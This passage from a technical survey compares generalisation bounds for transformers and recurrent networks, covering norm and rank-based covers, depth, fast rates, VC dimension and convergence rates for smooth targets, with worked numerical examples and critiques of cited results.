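A second lemma leads to the same result if the absolute values of each token's entries sum to at most 1. Every token is then a combination of the d basis vectors (or their negatives) with weights that sum to at most 1, so a cover that works on the basis vectors works on all tokens. The cover therefore has to be built for only d points, instead of the nT points in the earlier argument.

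For a single layer, Trauger and Tewari need to cover only W_QK. They bound the effect of the other matrices directly inside the Rademacher complexity, where each contributes a factor equal to its norm limit. The complexity is of order b √(ln d) · ln n/√n times these factors. With H heads, the complexity is H times as large, so the required n grows as H². Predicting a masked word from a vocabulary of size K multiplies the bound by about √K, so a vocabulary of 30,000 multiplies the required n by about 30,000.

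The sum of absolute entries, b, can be large even when the spectral norm is small. The 64 × 64 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 but b = 64, and for this b the logarithm of the cover's size at ε = 0.1 is about 3.7 million. A direct cover of all d × d matrices with spectral norm at most q needs at most (1 + 2q/ε)^(d²) matrices. For q = 1 and the same d and ε, the logarithm of this number is about 12,500. This cover also works for every token and does not depend on T.

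For sparse matrices, the norm-based bound is the smaller of the two. If W_QK has a single nonzero entry, of size 5, and d = 1,024, Maurey's argument gives about 36,000, while the direct count gives 4.8 million. The norm-based bound is therefore useful for wide models in which few entries matter, but it can be worse than a count of weights for dense models.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, had already proved a length-independent bound of the counting type for encoder models such as BERT, in which each position attends to the whole input. Their proof uses the fact that reordering the tokens, with their position codes attached, only reorders the outputs. Trauger and Tewari point out that the norms appear in this bound only inside a logarithm, but the number of weights appears outside it, so the bound is weak for models with many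 more weights than training sequences. If the norms are unlimited, a bound that counts parameters again depends on ln T, because a head with unlimited scores can single out any of the T positions.

### Low rank, and the extra ln n

A query-key matrix usually has low rank. If W_Q and W_K map tokens of dimension d = 512 to vectors of dimension 64, their product is a 512 × 512 matrix of rank at most 64. A d × d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) free parameters, which is 61,440 for d = 512 and r = 64, compared with 262,144 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size.

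Truong (2024), in *On Rank-Dependent Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers*, builds a cover for d × d matrices of rank r by factoring each matrix into two sets of orthogonal directions and r singular values, then covering each part separately. The logarithm of the cover's size is r(2d − r) ln(C/ε), where C depends on the norm limits.

The same cover removes the factor of ln n in both earlier bounds. Chaining integrates the square root of the log-cover over all scales ε. If the log-cover is b²/ε², the integrand is b/ε, and the integral diverges at zero. The proof therefore has to stop at a scale of about b/√n, and the integral down to that scale produces the ln n. Truong uses the norm-based cover at coarse scales and the parameter count at fine scales, so the integral converges. The gap is then of order 1/√n.

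The gain is modest in practice. It begins only when n exceeds roughly the number of free parameters, because the logarithm stops growing above that point. For the matrix above and a million training sequences, the factor falls from about 6.9 to 5.5, apart from the norms. Truong proves the bound for one layer and only sketches the extension to several.

Trained matrices are rarely exactly low-rank, but their singular values may fall quickly. If we keep only the r largest singular values, the matrix's product with a token vector of Euclidean norm 1 changes by at most the (r+1)-th largest. The bound therefore applies approximately, with a rank that depends on the accuracy we want.

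### What happens with depth

In a multi-layer transformer, an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Suppose two versions of a layer's input differ by at most ε at every position, and all token vectors have length at most 1. Let q, v and c be upper bounds on the spectral norms of the layer's W_QK, W_V and output matrix, respectively.

- Each score involves two tokens, so it changes by at most 2qε.
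- The absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most 4qε, which moves the average by at most 4qvε.
- The vectors W_V x_j change as well, which adds vε.

The layer therefore multiplies the difference by at most

F = cv(1 + 4q),

if its activation function has slope at most 1. T does not appear, so the bounds of Edelman and colleagues and Trauger and Tewari extend to L layers without a new dependence on length. But an error in the first layer passes through L − 1 further layers, and the required n grows like F^(2(L−1)).

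Edelman and colleagues state that the exponential growth with depth disappears when all spectral norms are at most 1. The calculation above does not support this, because F is still 5 when c = v = q = 1. With 12 layers, the later factors multiply to about 49 million, and n increases by a factor of that number squared, about 2.4 × 10^15. With q = 1, F falls to 1 only if cv is at most 1/5.

The factor of 5 is pessimistic, but a layer with unit norms can still enlarge differences between inputs. Take two one-dimensional tokens, 1 and −1, and set all weights to 1. The head's output at the first token is tanh(1), about 0.762. Moving the tokens to 0.99 and −0.99 lowers the output by 0.016, which is 1.6 times the change in each token. In this example the effect does not build up over many layers, since the tokens shrink towards zero, but the proofs have to allow for the worst case in every layer.

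In practice, layer normalisation rescales every token to a fixed length. Edelman and colleagues replace it with a projection that only shortens tokens longer than 1, which never increases the distance between two tokens. Real normalisation can increase that distance. For example, two opposite tokens of length 0.001 are 0.002 apart before rescaling to length 1 and 2 apart afterwards. The theorems do not cover real normalisation unless something keeps tokens away from zero.

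Skip connections raise a layer's factor from F to at most 1 + F.

A bound that counts weights is much less sensitive to depth, because F appears only inside a logarithm. For 12 layers with F = 5, the later layers add about 18 per weight to the logarithm. The finite-precision baseline has only 11 per 16-bit weight, so counting bits again gives the better guarantee.

### Norms that must grow with the length

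Even if the formula does not contain T, longer sequences may need more data because the task may require weights with larger norms.

Suppose the label of a sequence of T random bits is 1 if the bits at three hidden positions are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Each label gives at most one bit of information about where the positions are. There are 161,700 possible triples for T = 100 and about 1.7 × 10^11 for T = 10,000, so any learner needs at least 18 sequences to find the right triple reliably in the first case and 38 in the second. The sample complexity of a class that can represent all these rules must therefore grow with T, and a bound that doesn't contain T must contain something else that increases.

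In attention, that can be the size of the scores. Suppose a head must put 90% of its weight on s relevant positions, whose scores exceed all others by γ. These positions receive a share s e^γ/(s e^γ + T − s) of the weight, so γ must be at least ln(9(T − s)/s). For s = 3, this is 5.7 at T = 100 and 10.3 at T = 10,000. With tokens of length 1, the scores lie between −q and q, so q must be at least γ/2. The n required by Trauger and Tewari's one-layer bound grows with the square of the norm of W_QK. If the norm grows in proportion to γ, the bound requires about 3.3 times as much data for the longer sequences. In a four-layer network where every layer has to focus this sharply, the factors F alone increase the required n about 29-fold.

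If the head kept its scores small, the relevant tokens would contribute only a share of order s/T to the average, and later weights would have to grow in proportion to T to recover them. Edelman and colleagues use large scores when they construct transformers for such rules. Their limit on the norm of W_Q grows like ln(Ts), while the limits for the other attention matrices grow with s but not with T.

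Their experiments are consistent with slow growth. When they trained transformers to find a hidden rule of this kind with three relevant bits, the number of training sequences needed grew more slowly than T. In example runs with T = 400, the model overfitted on 100 sequences but learned the rule from 200.

Trauger and Tewari tested the assumption of constant norms more directly. They trained a one-layer model with two heads on 300 sequences, labelled by the majority vote of nine hidden bits, at lengths from 20 to 200. Neither the generalisation gap nor the sum of absolute weights showed a trend with length. But I doubt this test would detect logarithmic growth. The necessary difference in scores, by the formula above, rises only from 2.4 to 5.2 over this range, which could easily go unnoticed in a sum over thousands of weights.

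### Excess risk at the rate 1/n

All these bounds have the slow rate. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for 1/n with a modified Rademacher complexity. Let g_f(z) be the loss of f on an example z minus the loss of the best transformer in the class, and let τ_1, …, τ_n be random signs. The offset Rademacher complexity is

E sup_f [ (1/n) Σ τ_i g_f(z_i) − (β/n) Σ g_f(z_i)² ].

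The first sum measures how well the excess losses correlate with noise, as in the ordinary definition, and the second penalizes their size. If the root mean square of g_f on the sample is s, the first term is typically about s/√n and the penalty is βs². For any s, s/√n − βs² is at most 1/(4βn). For a finite class of N predictors, the complexity is at most (1 + ln N)/(2βn).

For a multi-layer transformer, Li and colleagues state that the expected excess risk of the ERM over the best transformer in the class is at most

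(2M/n) · (1 + ln N(δ)) + 8κδ.

N(δ) is the average size of a cover with accuracy δ on the training inputs. The loss changes by at most κ times the change in the output, and M is 2κ times the sum of the limit on the best predictor's output and the limit on the final weight vector.

The step from excess risk to the offset complexity needs the usual variance condition for fast rates. Li and colleagues say that their method avoids assuming this condition. Their proof instead assumes that g_f lies between 0 and M, which implies the condition because g_f² is then at most M g_f. But g_f is negative on any example where f has a smaller loss than the benchmark, and this can happen even though the benchmark has the smallest average loss.

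A simple case shows that the theorem fails without a further assumption. Suppose all inputs are identical, so a transformer can only output a constant, and the norm limits allow constants from −1 to 1. The labels are 1 or −1, with mean 1/√n, and the loss is the absolute error, which the paper's assumptions allow. The best constant is 1. But with probability of about 16%, the training labels have a negative mean and the ERM is −1, whose risk is 2/√n higher. The expected excess risk is about 0.32/√n, while the stated bound falls at the faster rate (ln n)/n.

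Bounded squared loss avoids this problem if the best transformer in the class is also the best of all predictors. The mean excess loss then equals the mean squared distance between f and the best predictor, and the excess loss on any example is at most proportional to the distance between their predictions on that example. Otherwise, avoiding the problem would require a convex class. Transformers, like recurrent networks, do not form one, because representing the average of two models with H heads generally requires 2H heads.

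The norm-based version of the theorem has a second problem. Li and colleagues insert the logarithm of (γ + η)³/δ², where γ and η collect the norms. But this expression is already the logarithm of the cover's size in the deep bound of Trauger and Tewari, so one logarithm is extra. Without the extra logarithm, the bound is of order 1/(nδ²) + δ for fixed norms. The best choice of δ gives a rate of n^(−1/3), which is worse than the slow rate from ordinary chaining.

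A fast rate needs a cover whose log size grows only like ln(1/δ), and counting free parameters gives one. The rank-based version of the theorem uses such a cover but takes it from the first version of Truong's paper, where the factor r/2 is too small, since a matrix with a single row has rank 1 but d free weights. The revised version of the paper uses r(d + k − r) for a d × k matrix. With this cover, δ = 1/n and the variance condition, the method gives an excess risk of order P(L ln F + ln n)/n for F above 1, where P is the number of free parameters.

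The table shows how the bounds grow when the norms and position codes stay fixed. The last row bounds the excess risk and includes these corrections; the other rows bound the generalisation gap.

| Bound | Layers | Conditions on the weights | Growth with T | Growth with depth and norms | Rate in n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | any | spectral norms and column lengths | √ln(nT) | F^(L−1) | ln n/√n |
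| Trauger and Tewari | any | sums of absolute entries; also spectral norms if L > 1 | none | F^(L−1) | ln n/√n |
| Truong | one | rank and sum of column lengths | none | product of the norms | 1/√n |
| Count of all P weights | any | spectral norms | none | √(P L ln F) | 1/√n |
| Li and colleagues, corrected | any | rank and spectral norms, plus the variance condition | none | P L ln F | ln n/n |

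*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (Akman, Saldi and Yüksel, 2026) also bounds excess risk, but for sequences of one fixed length and a training method that treats the layers' weights as controls.

### Inputs without a fixed bound

Assuming bounded tokens is harmless for text with fixed embeddings, because a finite vocabulary has a token vector with the largest norm. Sensor readings may have no such limit, so Li and colleagues consider inputs whose tails fall as fast as those of a normal distribution. If a sequence's total norm exceeds a threshold, they shrink the sequence to that threshold and add the resulting error to the bound. With a threshold of order √ln n, they report a rate of √(ln n)/n.

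This threshold is too low for long sequences. If each of 1,000 tokens has 10 independent standard normal entries, a typical sequence has norm 100. With a million training sequences, √ln n is 3.7, so the procedure would shrink almost every sequence. The paper treats the scale of the tail as a constant, but it grows with T in this example.

By the softmax argument, the output depends on the largest change at any position, so shortening each token separately should work better. A threshold of only about √d + √(2 ln(nT)) then leaves nearly all tokens unchanged. In the same example, this threshold is 9.6, and it grows very slowly with T.

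For heavier tails, where the probability of a norm above x falls like x^(−β), Li and colleagues use a loss that limits the influence of outliers and report a rate of n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)). They give a threshold of n^(1/(β−2)), but in a bound that grows in proportion to the threshold, their rate corresponds to a threshold of n^(1/(β−1)). For β = 3, the reported rate is 1/√n, which is no faster than the slow rate even with the variance condition.

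## Counting parameters: the VC dimension of recurrent networks and transformers

Norm-based bounds become useless when the weights can be arbitrarily large, but the VC dimension can still be finite because it does not depend on the size of the outputs. With P parameters of b bits each, the VC dimension is at most bP. Real-valued weights can have infinitely many digits, so with them the VC dimension can grow with the sequence length T. How fast it grows depends strongly on the architecture.

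### How a recurrent network turns length into capacity

In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Koiran and Sontag (1996) studied networks with P parameters, including the initial state. These networks read T numbers one at a time and classify the sequence by whether the last output is positive. For the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the VC dimension is at least of order PT for some architectures and at most of order P⁴T² for all of them.

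The lower bound relies on storing a string of binary digits in one real number. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. Doubling it gives 1.25, so the first digit is 1. Subtracting that digit and doubling again gives 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Doubling once more gives 1, so the third digit is 1. A recurrent network can do this with the same few weights at every step, so it can read more digits on a longer sequence without more parameters.

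Koiran and Sontag store m such numbers. Each test sequence is zero except at one step j, where its value is a whole number i between 1 and m. At that step, the network outputs the digit it is currently reading from the i-th number. Each stored digit is thus the label of exactly one test sequence, so the labels can be chosen freely by choosing the digits. The construction uses 14m + 2 weights and two idle steps at the end. With P = 1,000 and T = 1,000, it can label 71 × 998 = 70,858 sequences in every possible way. These networks use both linear and threshold units, but sigmoid units can imitate both on any finite set of sequences.

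Doubling also doubles every disturbance, so the network is expanding in the sense of the stability bounds, with a = 2. It needs about T bits of precision for each stored number, so a 16-bit number would have no bits left to read after 16 steps.

Koiran and Sontag get the upper bound by unfolding the network into a feedforward one with a copy of its N units for each of the T steps. A general theorem about sigmoid networks then gives a bound of (NT)²P², which is at most P⁴T². When P and T are both 1,000, P⁴T² is 10^18, while the lower bound is of order 10^6. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that, as far as they know, closing such gaps is still an open problem.

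### Updates that add little capacity

Much of this growth disappears if the state update is linear. The output after T steps is then a polynomial of degree T + 1 in the parameters, and Koiran and Sontag use a theorem that bounds the VC dimension by 2P log₂(8eD) for polynomials of degree D. For P = T = 1,000, this is about 29,000. If each step squares the state instead, the degree doubles, so its logarithm grows in proportion to T and the bound is of order PT. The VC dimension itself is of this order for every nonlinear polynomial activation.

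A network of N threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, has at most 2^N states. Koiran and Sontag count the possible rules for moving from one state to the next and obtain a VC dimension bound of order PN + P log(TP). If the inputs come from a fixed finite set, such as a vocabulary, the number of rules no longer depends on T, and neither does the bound.

For ReLU and other piecewise-polynomial activations, their lower bound is PT and their upper bound is P²T. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Combinatorial Graph Problems* (Akpinar, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel, 2019) extends the upper bound to ReLU networks with real-valued outputs. It uses the pseudo-dimension, which is the VC dimension of the task of deciding whether the output is at least r, where each test input has its own threshold r. For a network with N units, the required sample size n is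 of order N⁴T/ε², or P²T/ε², since P is about N².

The constants are large. For 30 units, T = 1,000, an excess risk of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the explicit formula of Akpinar and colleagues gives a sample size of about 2 × 10^15 sequences, compared with about 2.2 million for the finite-precision baseline at 16 bits per weight.

### What a little noise does

Noise destroys any memory stored in the thousandth digit of a number. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2023) proves a formal version of this. Each step of the model applies a sigmoid network, possibly with several layers, whose outputs lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every neuron's output. The prediction is the final output averaged over the noise, so it is deterministic. The weights can be arbitrarily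 large.

The loss is the ramp loss, as in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, here for labels of 1 and −1 and with a fixed margin. The sample size that suffices for an excess risk of ε is, up to a doubly logarithmic term, of order

(P log(PT/(εσ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Without noise, every learner needs at least order (PT + log(1/δ))/ε² sequences in the worst case. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove this for the same ramp loss, so the choice of loss does not explain the difference.

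Noise turns the state after each step into a probability distribution. The proof compares distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Suppose one step of network f and one step of network g, from the same state and input, always lead to distributions within ε of each other. Applying the same noisy step to two random states cannot increase the distance between their distributions, so each step adds at most ε, and the distance after T steps is at most Tε. In the stability argument, every step could instead multiply earlier errors by a.

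Covering a single step to accuracy ε/T is therefore enough, and the logarithm of that cover's size is of order P log(PT/(εσ)). The noise guarantees such a cover even for unbounded weights, because a huge weight can turn a tiny difference in its input into a jump in the output, but noise on the input smooths the jump.

For P = T = 1,000 and σ = 10^(−6), P log₂(T/σ) is about 30,000, compared with a million for PT. But the guarantee is now relative to the best *noisy* network. In the doubling network, this much noise obscures the digits after roughly the twentieth. The network can no longer implement rules that depend on those digits, and the resulting loss in accuracy becomes approximation error.

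Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani also suggest choosing σ below the computer's rounding error, so that the noisy and noise-free networks behave alike in practice. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, where the two networks can behave differently because small noise can grow. Noise of 10^(−9) reaches about 1 after 30 doublings. On a real computer, counting bits already gives a bound that does not depend on T. The proof also relies on bounded activations, and the ReLU case is open.

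### Counting the choices of a hard-attention transformer

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) determines the VC dimension of hard-attention transformers almost exactly. A hard-attention head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, splitting it equally among ties. Softmax attention approaches this as the scores are scaled up. The model has ReLU feedforward parts, real-valued weights and fixed position codes, but no layer normalisation. Its VC dimension is at most of order LP log(TP), and for some architectures at least of order LP log(TP/L).

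For the upper bound, we fix n sequences and let the weights vary. The signs of expressions in the weights determine whether one position outscores another and whether a ReLU is active. Once all these signs are fixed, including the zeros that mark ties, every head computes a fixed average and every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. The network's output is then a polynomial in the P weights.

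The signs of polynomials cannot vary freely. For instance, m linear functions of one variable change sign at no more than m points, which divide the line into at most m + 1 intervals, far fewer than the 2^m conceivable sign patterns. Hugh Warren generalised this in 1968 by proving that m polynomials of degree at most D in P variables have at most 2(2emD/P)^P sign patterns if m is at least P.

Each layer has at most about P heads, n sequences, T query positions and T² pairs of positions to compare, giving nPT³ polynomials of degree proportional to the depth L. By Warren's theorem, each layer multiplies the number of patterns by at most about (c·nT³L)^P for some constant c, so after L layers the logarithm of the total is at most of order LP log(nTL). Labelling n sequences in every possible way requires 2^n patterns, so n can be at most of order LP log(TP). The factor T³ has little effect on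 this bound because it appears only inside a logarithm. Depth contributes a full factor of L because the comparisons in each layer depend on the outcomes of those in earlier layers.

The same count improves the older bound for recurrent ReLU networks from order P²T to order PT log(PT), which is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. In these networks, the choices come in T rounds, one per time step, and the degree grows by one each round.

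State-space models with a fixed matrix A have a much lower VC-dimension bound. Within a layer, the update involves no choices and adds only about T to the degree. If ReLU networks separate the layers, the bound is of order LP log(TP), as for hard attention. If A depends on the layer's input through a piecewise-linear function, each layer multiplies the degree by about T, and the bound becomes L²P log(TP). This argument does not cover Mamba, whose update contains exponentials. Still, it suggests that capacity grows in proportion to T when the state passes through a nonlinearity at every step, but not from recurrence alone.

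### Reading log T digits at a time

Edelman and colleagues had already shown that the capacity of a fixed-size transformer can grow like log T, but their result left open whether log T multiplies the term for the parameters or is added to it. Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound in which it multiplies LP.

Their construction resembles the doubling network. Position t of the input stores the binary digits of the number t. For T = 1,000 there are nine usable digits, so the positions contain every possible string of nine labels. To give nine test sequences any desired labels, read the labels as the digits of a number s and store s in a weight. The head then has to look up position s. It uses the score

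2rt − t² = r² − (r − t)²,

which is highest at the position t nearest to the stored number r. The i-th test sequence displays only the i-th digit of each position number, so the head returns the i-th label.

One weight can hold L such addresses as successive digits in base 2T. After each lookup, the feedforward part subtracts the address just used and multiplies the rest by 2T, which makes the next address the leading digit. Each such weight therefore provides about L log₂ T labels. An ordinary ReLU network inside the transformer accounts for the remaining term, LP log(P/L).

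The recurrent network reads one digit per step for T steps, while the transformer reads log₂ T digits per layer for L layers, so the precision they need also differs greatly. For T = 1,000 and L = 2, the transformer's stored number has about 22 bits, and the recurrent network's has about 1,000. So only the transformer's lower bound can apply at ordinary numerical precision.

Yang and colleagues extend the count to transformers that write out a chain of tokens before they answer.

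### Why softmax is harder

The sign-pattern argument fails for softmax because exponentials of the scores are not polynomials in the weights. With two positions and scores s and 0, the first attention weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the standard sigmoid. A softmax transformer can therefore simulate a sigmoid network, so its VC dimension is at least as hard to bound.

The lower bound carries over to softmax attention because, on a finite set of sequences, multiplying the scores by a large enough constant brings softmax as close to hard attention as the retrieval construction requires. With unlimited weights, some softmax transformer architectures therefore also have capacity at least of order LP log T.

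Dooley and colleagues prove an upper bound of order T⁴ for any fixed architecture, with layer normalisation allowed. The constant depends on the architecture and therefore on P. Their proof counts exponentials and uses a theorem of Askold Khovanskii, which states that the solution set of a system of equations with q exponentials has at most about 2^(q²/2) separate pieces, apart from smaller factors. Attention computes an exponential for each pair of positions, so q is of order T² and the logarithm of this bound is of order T⁴. A theorem by Karpinski and Macintyre, which also underlies the bound P⁴T² for recurrent networks, converts this into a bound on the VC dimension.

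This bound, though loose, shows that no softmax architecture of fixed size can represent all symmetric rules on six symbols when T is large, even with infinitely precise weights. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, there are about T⁵/120 possible combinations of counts, and symmetric rules can label each of them freely. This number eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of T⁴ as T grows.

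Dooley and colleagues also give a lower bound of order T, but it requires freely chosen position codes. They store the answer for inputs with i ones in the code of position i, so one fixed set of weights can compute any symmetric rule on bits. The T codes therefore act as T extra parameters. For fixed codes and a fixed architecture, these results show only that the capacity lies between log T and T⁴.

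### Comparing the counts

The table gives orders of magnitude without constants. The numbers are upper bounds for P = T = 1,000 and L = 2, with logarithms to base 2.

| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ReLU | PT | PT log(PT) | 20 million |
| Recurrent, sigmoid | PT | P⁴T² | 10^18 |
| Recurrent, sigmoid, noise σ = 10^(−6) | – | P log(T/σ) | 30,000 |
| State-space with fixed A, ReLU between layers | – | LP log(TP) | 40,000 |
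| Transformer, hard attention, ReLU | LP log(TP/L) | LP log(TP) | 40,000 |
| Transformer, softmax | LP log T | T⁴, fixed architecture | 10^12 |
| Any of these, 16 bits per weight | – | 16P | 16,000 |

Only some of these rows are comparable. The ReLU recurrent network and the hard-attention transformer are, because both use real-valued weights and exact arithmetic. The lower bound for the recurrent network is a million, well above the transformer's upper bound of 40,000. This gap grows with sequence length, so for long sequences it exceeds any constant factors in the bounds. With the same number of parameters, the recurrent class therefore needs more data on its worst distribution than the transformer class needs on any distribution.

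The extra capacity consists of rules that use a thousand digits of one number, and few real tasks have that form, so it does not imply a need for more data on the same task. At 16 bits per weight, neither class can have a VC dimension above 16,000, and the argument for a difference no longer holds. The upper and lower bounds in the softmax and sigmoid rows are too far apart to support a ranking in either direction. The table also does not account for how many parameters each architecture needs for a given task, and precision does not always determine that number. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) proves limits, at any precision, on how well constant-depth recurrent and state-space models can look up a position named at the end of the input.

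### Why some norm bounds contain no log T

A lower bound of order log T is compatible with Trauger and Tewari's bound, which does not depend on length, because the lower bound allows weights of any size. A softmax head needs scores of order log T to focus sharply, as in the example with three hidden bits.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) uses position codes with only order log T dimensions. The inner product of a code with itself is at least 3/4, and that of two different codes is at most 1/4. If the head multiplies these products by β, the correct position's score exceeds every other score by at least β/2. Setting β = 2 ln(9(T − 1)) is enough to give the correct position 90% of the attention. This value is about 18 for a thousand positions and 32 for a million.

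Now suppose that a norm limit keeps all scores between −q and q. Any two scores then differ by at most 2q, so no position can receive 90% of the weight once T exceeds about e^(2q)/9, or about 2,400 positions for q = 5. Up to that length, adding positions gives the head more positions it can single out. Beyond it, the capacity the head gains from lookups this sharp stops growing. The bound can therefore depend on the norms and not on T.

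If the norms grow just enough to keep the lookup sharp, they make the norm-based bound depend on sequence length again. With the codes above, W_QK can be β times the identity matrix, and the absolute values of its entries sum to order (log T)². The n required by Trauger and Tewari's one-layer bound grows with the square of this sum, or like (log T)⁴ apart from smaller factors. Counting parameters for the same head with hard attention gives about (log T)³, because the matrix has order (log T)² entries. Under both methods, the required n therefore grows as a power of log T.

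This agreement depends on tokens having bounded norm. The lookup head of Dooley and colleagues encodes position i with the numbers i and i², so token norms grow like T². Norm-based bounds then also grow like a power of T. Dooley and colleagues point out that if input norms grow fast enough, even the T⁴ bound is better than the norm-based ones.

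## Approximation error and convergence rates for smooth targets

Bounds based on norms or parameter counts leave out the approximation error. Bounding that error requires an assumption about the target, the function that gives the expected output for each input sequence. The most common is smoothness.

### Balancing the two errors

A target has Hölder smoothness β = r + ω, where r is a whole number and 0 < ω ≤ 1, if its partial derivatives up to order r are bounded and those of order r differ between any two inputs by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs raised to the power ω. For β = 1 the slope of the function is bounded, and for β = 2 the slope also cannot change abruptly. The input is a window of T tokens with d numbers each, so the target depends on D = dT numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

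A ReLU network of fixed depth with P weights can approximate any such target to within order P^(−β/D). In squared loss, the approximation error is therefore of order P^(−2β/D). The estimation error is of order P/n apart from logarithms, because bounded squared loss has the fast rate when the benchmark is the best of all predictors. The two errors are equal when P = n^(D/(2β+D)), and the excess risk is then of order

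n^(−2β/(2β+D)).

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that this is the minimax rate. One can see why no method can beat it by dividing the input cube into cells of side h and giving the target a small bump, up or down, in every cell. Smoothness β limits the height of the bumps to order h^β. A cell receives about nh^D samples, so the noise in their average is about 1/√(nh^D). If the bumps are no higher than that, no method can reliably tell their direction from the data, and the squared error stays at order h^(2β). Setting h^β equal to 1/√(nh^D) gives h = n^(−1/(2β+D)) and the rate above.

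For β = 2, d = 4 and a window of 8 tokens, D is 32 and the rate is n^(−1/9), so halving the excess risk takes 2^9 = 512 times as much data. With a window of 16 tokens, it takes 131,072 times as much. The requirements are this large because there are so many cells to fill. Even with the 8-token window, cutting each of the 32 axes in half produces over four billion cells, so a million sequences leave almost all of them empty.

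### Recurrent networks on dependent data

Jiao, Wang and Yan (2024) prove in *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression* that deep recurrent networks with ReLU reach the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. Their training sequences are overlapping windows of T tokens from a single series of n observations, so they are dependent, unlike those in most of the earlier theorems.

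The approximation half of the proof uses results for feedforward networks. Any feedforward network of width W and depth L that reads the whole window at once has an exact recurrent equivalent of width (d+1)W + 1 and depth 2L + 2T. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared approximation error is then of order (WL)^(−4β/D), and the logarithm of the covering number is of order (WL)². Both depend on W and L only through the product WL, so wide shallow networks and narrow deep ones reach the same rate. A narrow deep network needs fewer weights for the same accuracy, but its capacity grows like the number of weights times the depth, so the extra depth offsets the saving in weights.

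Jiao and colleagues assume β-mixing dependence, where β is unrelated to smoothness. For a stationary series, the mixing coefficient at gap k measures how much knowing the series up to now changes the probabilities of events at least k steps ahead. It is the largest change over all such events, averaged over the possible pasts. The series is exponentially mixing if the coefficient falls like exp(−ck^r) for some positive c and r, and algebraically mixing if it falls only like k^(−r).

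The proof cuts the series into blocks of T tokens and sorts them into l subsequences, each containing every l-th block. Within a subsequence the blocks are far apart, so the proof can replace them with independent blocks. This adds an error of about the number of blocks times the mixing coefficient at gap lT. For fixed T, the estimation error is then that of about n/l independent sequences instead of n.

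Under exponential mixing, a spacing l of order (log n)^(1/r) makes the replacement error negligible, so dependence costs only a logarithmic factor. Under algebraic mixing, l has to grow like a power of n, and the rate falls to

n^(−2rβ/((r+1)D + (2r+4)β)).

In the example with D = 32 and β = 2, the exponent is r/(9r + 10). For r = 10 the exponent is 1/10, so halving the excess risk takes 1,024 times the data instead of 512 times. For r = 1 it is 1/19, and halving the risk takes 524,288 times the data. Ignoring constants, a million observations with r = 1 require a spacing of about 1,400, so each subsequence contains about 87 of the 125,000 blocks.

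This loss may come from the proof rather than the data. Jiao and colleagues call the algebraic rate suboptimal and point to earlier work in which the rate for independent data remains optimal under certain β-mixing conditions. The loss is even larger under a broader assumption. *Excess risk bound for deep learning under weak dependence* (Kengne, 2023) covers feedforward networks on series that need not be mixing, but its bound approaches n^(−1/2) only for very smooth targets. In the example, the bound falls more slowly than n^(−1/18). For recurrent models, *ParaRNN* (2026) bounds the prediction error of an architecture designed for parallel computation.

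All these rates describe how fast the excess risk falls as n grows, not how large it is at a given n. For independent data, the recurrent theorem includes a factor of (log n)^6, which is about 7 million when n is a million. The network's width includes a factor of 3^D, which is about 2 × 10^15 when D = 32.

### Targets with a recursive form

A faster rate needs a narrower class of targets. Kohler and Krzyżak (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of a deep recurrent neural network estimate*, consider outputs that depend on the past through a single number s:

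y_t = G(x_t, s_{t−1}) + noise, s_j = H(x_j, s_{j−1}),

where the recursion starts from zero k steps before t. Both G and H are functions of only d + 1 numbers. If they have smoothness β, the excess risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d+1)), apart from a factor (log n)^6, whatever the number of past steps k. For β = 2 and d = 4 the rate is n^(−4/9), so halving the excess risk takes about 4.8 times the data instead of 512. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 180 times the data, compared with a billion times for the generic target.

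Kohler and Krzyżak give their network the same structure as the target. One part learns H and feeds its output back at the next step, and a second part learns G. They assume that the inputs x_t are independent over time, which rules out most real time series. They also assume that a change in s changes the outputs of G and H by at most C times as much.

The constant still depends on the number of past steps, k. If the learned H is wrong by ε at each step, the error in s after k steps can reach ε(1 + C + … + C^(k−1)), the same growth factor as in the stability bounds. For C = 1.5, this is about 32ε after 7 steps and about 380,000ε after 30. A rate that does not depend on k is therefore useful for long pasts only if the recursion does not amplify errors.

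In *Nonparametric GARCH*, Deng, Shen and Chan (2026) prove a convergence rate for a target that depends on an unlimited past, assuming that the variance recursion contracts. GARCH models describe financial returns whose variance changes over time. The variance at time t is an unknown function of the last p returns and the last q variances. Because the variances are unobserved, Deng and colleagues start with a constant guess for all of them and train a feedforward network to predict each squared return from past returns and guessed variances. The network's outputs become the new guesses, and the procedure repeats. The true recursion shrinks differences between past variances, so the effect of the first guess fades geometrically, and about log n rounds are enough.

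The average squared error of the estimated variances is then of order n^(−2β/(2β+p+q)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the series. Deng and colleagues also prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate when β ≥ 1. With one past return, one past variance and β = 2, the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. Including more lags than necessary does not change the rate. Forecasts of new values have the same rate under additional stationarity and mixing conditions.

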